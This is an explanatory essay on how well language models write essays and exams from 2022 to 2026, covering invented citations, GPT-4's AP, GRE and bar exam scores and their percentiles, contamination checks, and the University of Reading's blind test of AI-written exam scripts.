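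Warner supplied some of the best evidence for their side. GPT-3 had failed creative writing, the least formulaic of the four subjects in EduRef's test. Warner asked ChatGPT for a short story, got one in about a minute and thought it "perfectly okay" for an introductory class. The story improved when he asked for more atmosphere, and again when he asked for the style of Molly Ivins, a political columnist. He also had "little confidence" that teachers could keep inventing assignments that the program couldn't handle. His criticism was aimed at schools, and he clearly thought the technology had improved.

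An essay on the Civil War might be called trivial because a teacher can assign it in one line, or because the teacher may learn nothing from the answers. One line is enough because every student already has years of speech and reading and some sense of what counts as a reason. A machine has to acquire all of that before it can write the essay.

The formula argument helps show how large the advance was. By the end of 2022, a program could write a passable essay on a familiar question. None of the graders in these tests reported finding a new idea in these essays. O'Shea went further and doubted that a program could learn the imaginative side of thinking, such as making surprising and apt analogies, by mining text alone. He proposed no test of this claim, so it was a forecast.

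### Essays that the teacher never wanted

Devereaux's main argument is that students who hand in ChatGPT's essays miss the training the assignment is meant to provide, however good the essays are. He compares an essay assignment to teaching someone to forge nails. The instructor inspects each nail and explains its defects, but has no use for the beginners' nails themselves. An essay on whether Alexander deserves to be called "the Great" makes students think about greatness and gives them practice in the essay form. Most of all, it trains them to observe something, reach a conclusion and present it to another person with evidence, which they will have to do even in jobs where nobody writes essays.

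Krause makes a similar distinction between assigning writing and teaching it. A lecturer who just announces a topic and a word count is assigning writing, while teaching it involves drafts, comments from other students and revision. Warner collected his students' preliminary work, asked them to explain their choices and talked to them one by one. He expected this approach to keep working however good chatbots became.

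This is hard to fault as advice to teachers, but it concerns education and doesn't address what a machine can do. Even if students learn nothing from an essay a machine writes for them, anyone who wants to use the essay would still need to know whether it is good.

Both men also made a claim about the machine itself. Warner argues that ChatGPT cannot write at all because "writing is thinking", as Hillman reports in *How can I know what I think*, a review of *More Than Words*. Another review, The Bulwark's *Against the Bullshit Machines*, quotes him as saying that language models only generate syntax. His claim depends on the definition of writing. If writing requires a mind, then even a flawless dissertation produced by ChatGPT would not count as writing, so the claim doesn't help distinguish better machine essays from worse ones.

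Devereaux's argument was easier to test. An essay writer observes the subject, draws a conclusion, organises the evidence and communicates the result, and he argued that ChatGPT could do only the last of these. He doubted that gradual improvement would add the others, just as improving a can-opener never turns it into a mobile phone. He limited his verdict to the program as it stood in early 2023 and allowed that someone might solve the problem. Reasoning models with web search can now look things up and revise a thesis, and they are still language models that write one token at a time. The can-opener comparison was therefore too pessimistic, at least about research.

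Devereaux also suggested that if ChatGPT could produce a decent essay for a history assignment, the assignment was probably badly designed. The University of Manchester's *An Essay in Seconds* (2025) still treats AI-written essays mainly as a sign of broken assessment. That will sometimes be right, but if every success were blamed on the test, no essay could ever count in a machine's favour. Devereaux avoided this problem by specifying that a well-designed assignment demands a clear thesis, specific evidence and proper citation, of which citation is the easiest to check.

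### Invented sources, then and now

The complaint about made-up sources was also a complaint about the essays' reasoning. A student who cites an article has usually at least seen it, but a program that can invent a convincing reference may also produce a convincing argument with no substance. This was a fair criticism of the models of 2022. Sharples expected that companies might one day add tools to check references, but he thought the underlying weakness would remain because the program had no inspectable model of the world against which to judge its work.

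Models still often invent references when they have to answer from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. The models named a paper that does not exist in 55.4% of responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, as a careful student would, but 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the list of authors was right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically real but the co-authors were not.

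Invented citations also appear in finished work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audits 111 million references in research papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were of works that don't exist. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes the same problem in student dissertations and reports. Neither the estimate nor the description shows which tools the writers used. Some may have relied on a model without search, or pasted in a list without looking at it.

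Search greatly reduces invented references but has not eliminated them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited in answers to 100 research queries. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a huge archive of old web pages, had no record of it. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Topaz and colleagues, because a web address is not a full reference.

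On average, the agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8% for the simpler search models, but the agents varied a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent cited about 113 addresses per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15. OpenAI's agent cited 41 and invented 3.5%, or one or two. A marker who clicked on every link would probably catch either agent.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models from 2025 a short program that checks whether a link works, and let them correct their own answers to a set of expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used expert questions rather than student essays, and a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence. Still, a search engine and 83 lines of code removed most of the dead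 links, so such links are poor evidence that a language model can only ever produce the outward form of an essay. The model's ability also mattered, since the much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected.

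## GPT-4's exam essays: AP English, the GRE and the bar exam

Most of the evidence about ChatGPT's first essays came from one reader marking one text. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's results on about 30 exams designed for people. The bar exam result, a score in the top 10% of test takers, drew the most publicity. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, on three writing and literature exams that drew less attention but are closer to a college essay.

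### AP English and GRE essays

OpenAI took the AP essay questions from the 2022 exams. For the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, it used two essay tasks from a commercial preparation book. Each essay prompt included a top-scoring GRE essay as an example, to avoid unnaturally terse answers. GPT-4 wrote each answer once, and one or two contractors with experience grading such essays marked it. For most of the multiple-choice exams, the researchers first tested their method on a spare exam. They didn't do this for the essays because human grading took too long, so a better prompt might have earned a few more points.

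| Exam | Multiple choice | Written answers | Final score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Language | 53% | 53% | 2 out of 5 | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature | 73% | 39% | 2 out of 5 | 8th–22nd |
| GRE Writing | None | 67% | 4 out of 6 | About 54th |
| GRE Verbal | 98% | None | 169 out of 170 | About 99th |
| AP US History | 96% | 95% | 5 out of 5 | 89th–100th |

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored below a given result. AP percentiles come as ranges because so many students share each score. In 2024, according to College Board, 16.6% of AP English Language students got a 1 and 28.8% got a 2, so a 2 covered everyone from about the 17th percentile to the 45th. GPT-3.5 got the same scores as GPT-4, a 2 on both AP English exams and a 4 on GRE Writing, but its essays could still have been noticeably worse.

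GPT-4 scored a 2 on both AP English exams, but its essays explain the Literature result better than the Language one. Essays count for 55% of each exam. In English Language, GPT-4 did just as badly on the multiple-choice questions about reading and revising prose. Its essays earned 9.5 of the 18 available points, or 3.2 out of 6 each, which isn't far below the 3.45 that the average student got on the first of the three questions in 2025. Its Literature essays were clearly worse, with 7 points out of 18, and they lowered its overall score despite a decent multiple-choice result.

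In US History, GPT-4 lost one of 22 points on the written section, which has two essays and three short answers. The rubrics probably explain much of the difference from AP English. AP history graders give separate points for a thesis, for context and for specific evidence, so a writer with broad knowledge can earn many of them. AP English graders give up to four of an essay's six points for evidence and the commentary that explains it. Two of the three Literature questions also supply a poem or a passage of fiction to interpret, and factual knowledge helps much less with those.

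The history result is also relevant to the 2016 forecast. OpenAI generated these answers with a version of GPT-4 dated 23 February 2023, so the near-perfect mark from an experienced grader suggests that a leading lab's model could already write the essay in the month when the forum scorer counted it as a failure.

### Reasoning models and prose

GPT-4 wrote its exam essays without any separate reasoning beforehand. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, described another round of human exams and other tests, in which o1 beat the earlier GPT-4o on the great majority of reasoning-heavy tasks. In a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The scores in the announcement's appendix cover mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

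The announcement's best evidence about writing is a comparison in which people chose between anonymous answers to open-ended prompts. They strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks.

McLaughlin, in an essay on the limits of such models, attributes the unevenness to their training, which needs a clear signal of success that a philosophy essay doesn't give. McLaughlin argues that a program rewarded with a teacher's grades could never surpass the teacher. That may be a problem for anyone who wants original philosophy from a machine, but it doesn't prevent a good exam mark, which only requires matching what the teacher already rewards.

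Meta's report on Llama 3 and Anthropic's on Claude 3 contain similar tables of scores on human exams, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. GPT-4's two AP English scores reflect one model's first drafts in early 2023 and are not an upper limit on what later models can write.

### How GPT-4 passed the bar exam

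Most American states require future lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Multiple-choice questions account for 200 points, six half-hour essays for 120, and two 90-minute performance tests for 80. In a performance test, candidates write a legal document using a file of facts and a small set of legal sources. The pass mark ranges from 260 to 273, depending on the state.

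In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of GPT-4 the written questions from the July 2022 bar exam. They first released their results at the GPT-4 launch, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. Less than three months earlier, some of the same researchers had predicted that a model would pass the multiple-choice section within 18 months.

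Each essay prompt describes a situation, followed by three or four questions about it. The researchers gave GPT-4 these questions one at a time, lightly reworded into complete sentences, because this produced more detailed answers. They did the same with the performance tests. People taking the real exam don't get this help. Splitting up the questions also meant that GPT-4 never had to plan a complete essay, so the marks reflect short pieces of legal analysis more than sustained argument.

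Two of the study's four authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. Other lawyers who read samples without knowing their origin gave marks at least as high. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and ChatGPT averaged 3.0. Most states treat a 4 as a pass. GPT-4's scores ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence.

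GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on evidence law, for example. One question was about whether a court should admit an expert's testimony, which has to meet four conditions under the federal rules. ChatGPT's answer was slightly longer but left out one of the conditions and discussed a rule that the question didn't raise. GPT-4 covered all four and applied them to the facts. In some of its worst answers, GPT-4 miscalculated how a trust's assets should be distributed and muddled the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law.

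Katz and colleagues converted the written marks into exam points in direct proportion:

Essays: 4.2 / 6 × 120 = 84 points

Performance tests: 4.2 / 6 × 80 = 56 points

Adding the 157 points for multiple choice gives a total of 297, and OpenAI reported 298. Both are well above 270, the cutoff in many states, and much of the margin came from multiple choice. GPT-4 needed only 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270, an average mark of about 3.4.

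### One score, several percentiles

The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% is less well supported than the score itself. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no official percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez found no documented source for the figure in OpenAI's report. Katz and colleagues mention a score "approaching the 90th percentile" only in a footnote, citing an unspecified chart from a recent exam.

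A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile. Roughly 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates alone, and with the first-time candidates who passed.

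These estimates assume that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. One then needs only the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The mean for first-time candidates is 287.6. The standard deviation isn't public, but the share of candidates who fail reveals it. If *x* is the pass mark, μ the mean and *z* the point on a standard bell curve below which the right share of people fall, then:

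σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

With New York's pass mark and pass rate, this method gives results that imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's position among first-time candidates follows:

(298 − 287.6) / 34 = 0.31

On a bell curve, 62% of people are below a point 0.31 standard deviations above the mean, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile. About 30.2% of first-time candidates score below 270 and fail in most states. Taking them out of the comparison leaves 69.8%, of whom 62.0 − 30.2 = 31.8 points scored below GPT-4:

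31.8 / 69.8 = 46%

The results section of the article gives the 45th percentile for this group, in line with the calculation. The abstract says the 48th.

The same steps yield the essay percentiles. GPT-4's 140 written points fall just short of the first-time mean of 143.8. With a standard deviation of about 18, roughly 41.6% of first-time candidates did worse. Martínez then removed everyone with a written score below 135, which is half of 270 and excludes about 31.3% of the group:

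(41.6 − 31.3) / (100 − 31.3) = 15%

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

All these percentiles are for the same answers. First-time candidates are the fairest general comparison group, because the group includes nobody twice and isn't selected by its results. The 15th percentile is probably somewhat too low as a ranking among new lawyers, because the calculation leaves out people who write poorly but pass with a strong multiple-choice score, as GPT-4 itself could have done.

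The essay percentile is also sensitive to small differences in grading. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. Under the proportional conversion, nine points out of 200 is about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, and slightly lenient graders could easily have added that much.

The marks may contain some error. Official graders use a detailed point sheet for each question and practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues had no such rubric or training, they did not mark blind, and nobody knew what score the "good" answers had received. Martínez did not re-mark the essays, so these criticisms leave open whether the written score should be higher or lower. GPT-4 would probably still have passed, since its average could drop by 0.8 marks before it failed in a typical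 state.

Martínez also compares the models' written answers with those of the larger group of first-time candidates, and puts GPT-3.5 at about the 0th percentile and GPT-4 at the 42nd. That is a large improvement between two models released within four months of each other, even without the well-known 90th-percentile claim.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated exam may measure recall instead of reasoning. To check for contamination, OpenAI removed spaces and punctuation from each question, took three random strings of 50 characters and searched for them in the training text. It flagged the question if any of the three matched.

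The search found matches in GPT-4's training text for every AP English and GRE essay question. But GPT-4 did much worse on these essays than it probably would have if it had memorised good answers. A match is also weak evidence of memorisation, because the search looked only for the questions, not the answers. It may even have flagged questions that were new. Students sat the 2022 AP exams in May of that year, while GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021. AP English repeats much of its instructions from year to year and quotes published literature, and either could have caused a match, as could a small amount of newer training text.

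The check can also miss contamination. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that it would not catch a problem from the training data if the names and numbers had been changed. They used problems from a programming contest site to show that memorisation was a real concern. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

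This is strong evidence about programming problems, and it suggests testing essay writing with questions written after the training data ended. The bar exam's essay questions came close to that standard. They date from July 2022, ten months after the September 2021 cutoff, and OpenAI's check flagged none of the bar exam. GPT-4's average of 4.2 is therefore hard to attribute to memorized answers.

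Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of the objection, which testing on new questions doesn't fully answer. They describe memorisation as a spectrum. Even if a model has never seen a particular question, it has seen many similar ones, and it can succeed with shallower reasoning than a student needs. They mention an MBA exam question that ChatGPT got wrong after small changes of detail that would not have fooled a person. A reader of their post tried the question on GPT-4 several times and it answered correctly every time, though this was only a brief experiment.

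The performance tests offer better evidence, since a candidate can't answer them from memory. One concerned a marriage and the laws of two invented states, Franklin and Columbia. The candidate had to rely on the supplied cases even where they differed from real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this, but it averaged 4.2 on the performance tests, the same as on the essays. In the marriage case, it correctly chose Columbia's law for the annulment and recognised that a Franklin court could end the marriage but could not divide property in another state. ChatGPT chose the wrong law and claimed the Franklin court had powers it didn't have.

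To identify correctly which state's law applied, GPT-4 had to connect the facts in the file with the rules in the library, which is modest but real legal reasoning. It could not have done so just by imitating the form of other legal memos.

### Exams and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the bar exam is a good measure of the ability to do legal work. Professional exams emphasize knowledge because it is easy to test, and knowledge is where language models are strongest. But lawyers can look things up, and they spend their days on tasks that no standard exam reproduces. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather study how well professionals do their jobs with the help of AI.

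Martínez agrees that multiple-choice questions in particular are unlike most of what lawyers do, and treats the essays as the better guide. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez concludes from GPT-4's weaker essays that language models by themselves struggle with tasks closer to lawyers' daily work. The marks only partly support this, because GPT-4 did as well on the performance test, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's job, as on the ordinary essays.

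Inventing cases is a serious fault in legal practice, but the bar exam doesn't test for it. The performance test gives candidates the cases they need, and an essay can earn good marks without citing any, whereas a lawyer has to find real ones. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned after they cited cases that an AI system had invented. GPT-4 could pass the exam and still invent cases, so its score gave clients little reason to trust an unchecked brief.

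### Tests designed for people

An exam score is useful mainly for what people can infer from it. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners would disqualify a student who had seen the exam paper the night before, whatever the score. The answers might be excellent, but they would no longer show what the student knew.

Sühr and colleagues extend this into a general argument against using human tests to measure human-like traits in machines. They write that a heart monitor attached to a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists and exam boards choose questions and interpret scores by studying a particular human population, so the same score may not mean the same thing outside it.

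Their technical condition is measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(X | ξ = *y*)

Here X is the scores, ξ the trait the test should measure, *y* a level of that trait, *g* a group and F the probability distribution of the scores. The condition is met when everyone at the same level of the trait has the same chance of each score, whatever their group. Suppose a student and a language model understand a poem equally well, but the model writes smoother sentences. If graders reward smoothness, the model will get the higher mark, and the marks won't measure understanding on a common scale.

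GPT-4's results give some reason to take this seriously. It scored 169 out of 170 on GRE Verbal but wrote only middling GRE essays, and it lost a single point on the written part of AP US History but got a 2 in English Literature. Few people show either combination. A person's high score in one subject is a fair guide to their scores in related subjects, but GPT-4's high scores were a poor guide.

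Still, Sühr and colleagues show that invariance fails for personality questionnaires, which is a reason to test exam essays for the same problem but doesn't prove that the essays have it. The objection also applies only to inferences about an underlying ability. If a competent grader gives an essay 4 out of 6 without knowing who wrote it, the essay is worth a 4, and a person who needs an essay of that standard can use it.

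Exams may also work better for comparing one model with another. Sühr and colleagues accept this use, citing research in which models kept roughly the same ranking on new versions of a test even though their scores changed. They add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. OpenAI gave no details of how it built GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-4 and other models meet this condition.

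The comparison also needs identical prompts. When Martínez repeated the bar exam's multiple-choice section, GPT-4 answered 70.9% correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples and a more careful prompt. That change alone moved it from the 64th percentile of first-time candidates to the 87th. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT the same written questions in the same format, and GPT-4 scored higher on all eight. The two models' final scores were the same in AP English and GRE Writing. The points for individual essays would be more informative, and GPT-4's 7 out of 18 in Literature left plenty of room for later models to score higher.

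## The University of Reading's blind test

The lawyers who graded GPT-4's bar exam knew that a program had written the answers. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues at the University of Reading in England avoided that problem by submitting GPT-4's answers to real exams under the names of 33 invented psychology students and collecting the marks. They describe the test in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024).

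### Thirty-three invented students

The psychology department set these exams online. Students took them at home, without supervision, and could use their course materials, books and the internet. University rules forbade AI.

The researchers entered exams in five modules of the bachelor's degree, two from the first year, two from the second and one from the final year. These were all the online exams for which the department could pay extra markers. In three of them, candidates had two and a half hours to answer four questions out of six, in up to 200 words each. In the other two, they had eight hours to write one 1,500-word essay.

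GPT-4 wrote 63 of the exam scripts, and real students wrote the other 1,134. GPT-4's share stayed near 5% partly because two of the researchers had to submit all its scripts by hand on the day of each exam. They also worried that a large batch of unedited AI answers would look suspiciously alike.

The prompt was one sentence that gave the exam question and a word count, and asked for references to academic literature but no reference list. GPT-4 was bad at judging length, so the researchers requested 160 words to stay within 200, and 2,000 words to get close to 1,500. When an essay still came out short, they typed "Please continue your response" and joined the pieces without adding a linking sentence. If several invented students had to answer the same question, the researchers pressed the "regenerate" button to get each new answer. They discarded no answers, and edited them only to delete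 stray reference lists and format the essays' headings.

GPT-4 had much less help here than language models had in earlier tests. EduRef's project manager had picked the better of two GPT-3 papers, and Katz and colleagues had given GPT-4 the bar exam's essay questions piece by piece. But the Reading researchers helped with one final-year question, for which students had to find a well-designed object and explain its design using the principles of Donald Norman, a usability expert. The researchers chose a revolving door with push plates and asked GPT-4 to explain why it was good, so the program didn't have to supply its own example.

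The exam format also suited GPT-4. Students had to cite only an author's name and a year in the text, with no reference list. A marker can't easily check an invented "(Smith, 2014)" without a title or a journal, so GPT-4's tendency to invent sources mattered less than it would have in a term paper.

### What the markers noticed

Academic staff and trained PhD students graded the anonymous scripts with the department's usual rubric. When several people marked the same module, they first marked a few scripts together and settled their differences. A moderator then read a random sample, along with every script that had failed or raised a concern. The university's ethics lead had classed the project as quality assurance, so the researchers did not need the markers' consent and told them about it only afterwards.

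These markers had reason to watch for AI-written answers. In its guidance, the department told them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material not taught on the module, and citations that didn't support the claims beside them. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and some markers had put exam questions into it to compare its answers with scripts they suspected.

The markers still raised a concern about only four of the 63 AI scripts, so 94% went unchallenged. Scarfe and colleagues counted concerns of any kind. Only two of the four reports mentioned AI, so 97% of the scripts passed without any mention of it.

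This is weaker evidence than it seems about whether markers can recognise AI writing. Reporting a script starts a misconduct case, and a marker who strongly suspects AI use may be unable to prove it. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024) suggested that some markers might have kept quiet for that reason, or to avoid the extra work. The published detection rates also cover only the AI scripts. Markers would have shown a little ability to tell the two apart if they had reported almost none of the real students, but no ability if they had reported 6% of them too.

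All four reports concerned short answers. None concerned an essay, although only the essay exams had software that compared scripts with existing texts. Scarfe and colleagues take this as a sign that the lack of such software didn't make the short answers harder to catch. There were too few essays to tell. Markers reported four of the 46 short-answer scripts, or 8.7%, and at the same rate they would have reported none of the 17 essays about a fifth of the time:

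(1 − 0.087)¹⁷ ≈ 0.21

The marks matter more than the reports for judging how well GPT-4 wrote, because a marker who suspected a script but didn't report it still had to grade it.

### A lead of half a class

| Module | Format | Student scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts reported | Chance that AI beat an equal group of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
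| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | Nearly 100% |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 19% |

In the first four modules, GPT-4's median mark was an upper second or a first, higher than the students' median. Its average lead across all five modules was just over half a class, or a little more than five marks on the British scale. The lead was widest in a first-year module, where it approached a full class and GPT-4's median was a first.

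Two markers often differ by more than five marks on the same essay, but random disagreement is unlikely to favour the same side in four separate modules. The grade comparisons leave out the four scripts that markers reported. This probably makes little difference, because one or two low marks would barely move a median taken over about 15 scripts.

Newspapers often repeated another figure from the study, an 83.4% chance that AI would outperform students. Scarfe and colleagues calculated it by resampling their data. For a module with 16 AI scripts, they drew 16 student scripts at random and checked whether GPT-4's median mark was higher than that group's. They then put the student scripts back and repeated the draw 100,000 times.

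This comparison is between groups, and comparing groups can make a moderate advantage look overwhelming. Suppose that 30% of the students on a module score above GPT-4's median. The median of 15 random students is higher than GPT-4's only if at least eight of them score above it, which happens in 5% of draws. GPT-4 would then win 95% of the time, even though 30% of the students scored above its median. With groups of three, it would win 78% of the time with the same advantage.

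The overall figure also depends heavily on the smallest module. It matches a plain average of the five modules, if the four best results average 99.5%:

(4 × 99.5% + 19%) / 5 = 83.4%

The final-year module counts for a fifth of this average but had only three of the 63 AI scripts. Weighting each module by its number of AI scripts would give about 96%.

In the study, only 16% of student scripts got a higher mark than GPT-4's median on the same module. That is a strong result for a program given one sentence of instructions.

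### The final-year module

GPT-4's three final-year essays got marks towards the bottom of the students' range. Working back from the 19% shows how far down they were. GPT-4 wins a draw of three students when at least two of them score below its median, so if *q* is the share of the class below that median, and ties are left aside:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 0.19

This gives *q* ≈ 0.28, meaning that GPT-4's middle essay did better than about 28% of the class.

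Scarfe and colleagues say the result fits the view that the AI of the time struggled with abstract reasoning, which matters more in the final year. They were rightly wary of concluding more from three essays. The 19% means that three students picked at random from this class would have done worse than GPT-4 about one time in five. GPT-4's advantage probably did shrink in the final year, since its scripts in the earlier modules had clustered near the top, but the result is weak evidence that it was worse than the average final-year student.

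AI failed to outscore students on the three final-year essays. On the second-year essay exam, which had 14 AI scripts, GPT-4 almost always beat an equal-sized group of students. Times Higher Education reported that essays were the only questions on which AI had failed to outscore students, but that is true only of the final-year essays.

### How far the result reaches

The University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers undetected in real world test* (2024) describes the study as the largest and most robust blind test of its kind up to then. The study answers several doubts about earlier cases. The markers were doing their ordinary jobs and believed their marks would count towards somebody's degree. They didn't know that GPT-4 had written some of the answers, so they had no reason to be impressed by a machine or to try to catch one out. The researchers also submitted every answer GPT-4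 wrote, so its marks can't be due to someone choosing the best drafts.

However, the study provides weaker evidence about college essays than its headline suggests. Nearly three quarters of the AI scripts were sets of short answers, each about a paragraph long, that required accurate knowledge and brief explanation but hardly any sustained argument. Only 17 scripts were essays, and 14 of those came from one module in one department.

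First- and second-year psychology also suits a language model, because textbooks and websites cover it thoroughly. A few months earlier, ChatGPT had failed badly on Bret Devereaux's question about Roman military success. GPT-4 was a better model, but Reading's results don't show how it would have done in a history department.

Some of the real students may have used AI as well. In *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024), a poll of 1,250 British undergraduates published that February, 53% said they had used generative AI to help with assessments. Most of this use fell short of cheating. The most common use was to have concepts explained, while 13% had generated text for an assessment and only 5% had included such text without editing it.

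If GPT-4 wrote a few per cent of the "student" scripts, those scripts raised the students' marks, so the comparison slightly understates GPT-4's lead. Scarfe and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that students made AI answers worse by editing them, and note that some of the students who beat GPT-4 may have done so by correcting its mistakes. The data don't show which of these happened most, but unedited AI text was probably too rare in 2023 to explain a gap of half a class.

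The workload may have mattered more. In a module where 295 students each answer four questions, the markers have 1,180 short answers to read. Markers with that many to read have little time to look up an unfamiliar citation, and may give a clear, confident paragraph the benefit of the doubt. This is only a conjecture, because Scarfe and colleagues did not measure how long the markers spent on each script. If it is correct, GPT-4's marks reflect the conditions of a normal exam season, and a slower reader might have given lower ones.

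The researchers ended the paper by challenging readers to say which parts, if any, GPT-4 had written, and how anyone would prove it.

### Other comparisons with student essays

Steffen Herbold and colleagues had already published a larger comparison of complete essays in 2023, *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. They took 90 argumentative essays from a website where secondary-school students, generally non-native English speakers, post their writing for feedback. ChatGPT wrote two essays on each topic, one with GPT-3.5 and one with GPT-4. Teachers rated the essays on criteria such as logic, vocabulary and completeness, and scored ChatGPT's above the students' and GPT-4's highest.

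This was an early sign that the better model also wrote better essays, which the final scores for AP English had not shown. But the standard of comparison was low, because the human essays came from schoolchildren who were writing in a foreign language and had posted their work to get help with it. The study is much stronger evidence about progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than about university work.

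The Reading test covered one model at one time, so it can't show progress either. Hunt and Di Miceli (2026) tried to measure progress by repeating a test in *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*. In April 2024 and February 2026, they gave coursework essay tasks in biomedical science and in computer science education to the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Two people marked each essay on the British scale. Neither saw the other's marks, but both knew that every essay came from a chatbot. Their marks agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.76 in both years, where 1 is perfect agreement.

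Overall, the marks did not rise by a statistically significant amount. They rose clearly in computer science education but stayed flat in biomedical science. The markers' comments suggest one improvement, in critical analysis. In 2024 they often complained that essays lacked it, and in 2026 they seemed to do so less often.

The test was too small to show much more. The reported statistics imply 72 marks, two for each of 36 essays. The rise in computer science education is based on six essays from 2024 and six from 2026. Hunt and Di Miceli also treated the two marks for each essay as independent, which makes the rise look more certain than it is. In biomedical science, where the result was flat, 12 essays a year could easily be too few to detect a modest improvement. The test included no student essays for comparison. The markers may also have marked the later essays more harshly if they expected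 more from a chatbot in 2026 than in 2024.

They also checked the references. Adding up their counts for all three chatbots gives these totals:

| | April 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably invented, computer science education | 10 of 27 (37%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Probably invented, biomedical science | 25 of 53 (47%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Found, but cited for something else | 19 of 45 (42%) | 12 of 65 (18%) |

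The last row leaves out seven biomedical references that Gemini listed in 2026 without ever citing them in its text.

The totals improved, but mostly because of two very bad results in 2024. Gemini invented 22 of its 25 biomedical references that year. Without its biomedical essays, the share of invented references fell only from 24% to 20%. Copilot's biomedical references in 2024 were all real, but 10 of the 11 did not contain what the essays cited them for. By 2026 only 2 of 17 had this problem, although Copilot had also begun to invent some references.

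In a separate test, two of the chatbots got worse at writing to the requested length. ChatGPT fell from 97% of the requested number of words to 75%, and Copilot from 101% to 77%, while Gemini improved from 75% to 93%. Hunt and Di Miceli advise lecturers to set longer essays, because the programs struggled with them. This is unlikely to work for long, if it works at all. The Reading researchers got round the same problem in 2023 by asking GPT-4 to continue, and research agents now routinely write long reports.

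Because the study used free chatbots, the flat marks can't show how much the best AI systems had improved. In February 2026 a student who paid could use much stronger reasoning models and agents that searched the literature. The study fairly represents what someone could get from a free chatbot with a single prompt, which had improved less in two years than one might expect.

### Unsupervised work in 2026

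By autumn 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students, was treating the problem Reading had found in one department as a risk to degrees in general. On 11 November, it published *Making AI work for students* (2026) with Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching. The report concludes that people can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the work is meant to test. It adds that software for detecting AI writing is unreliable.

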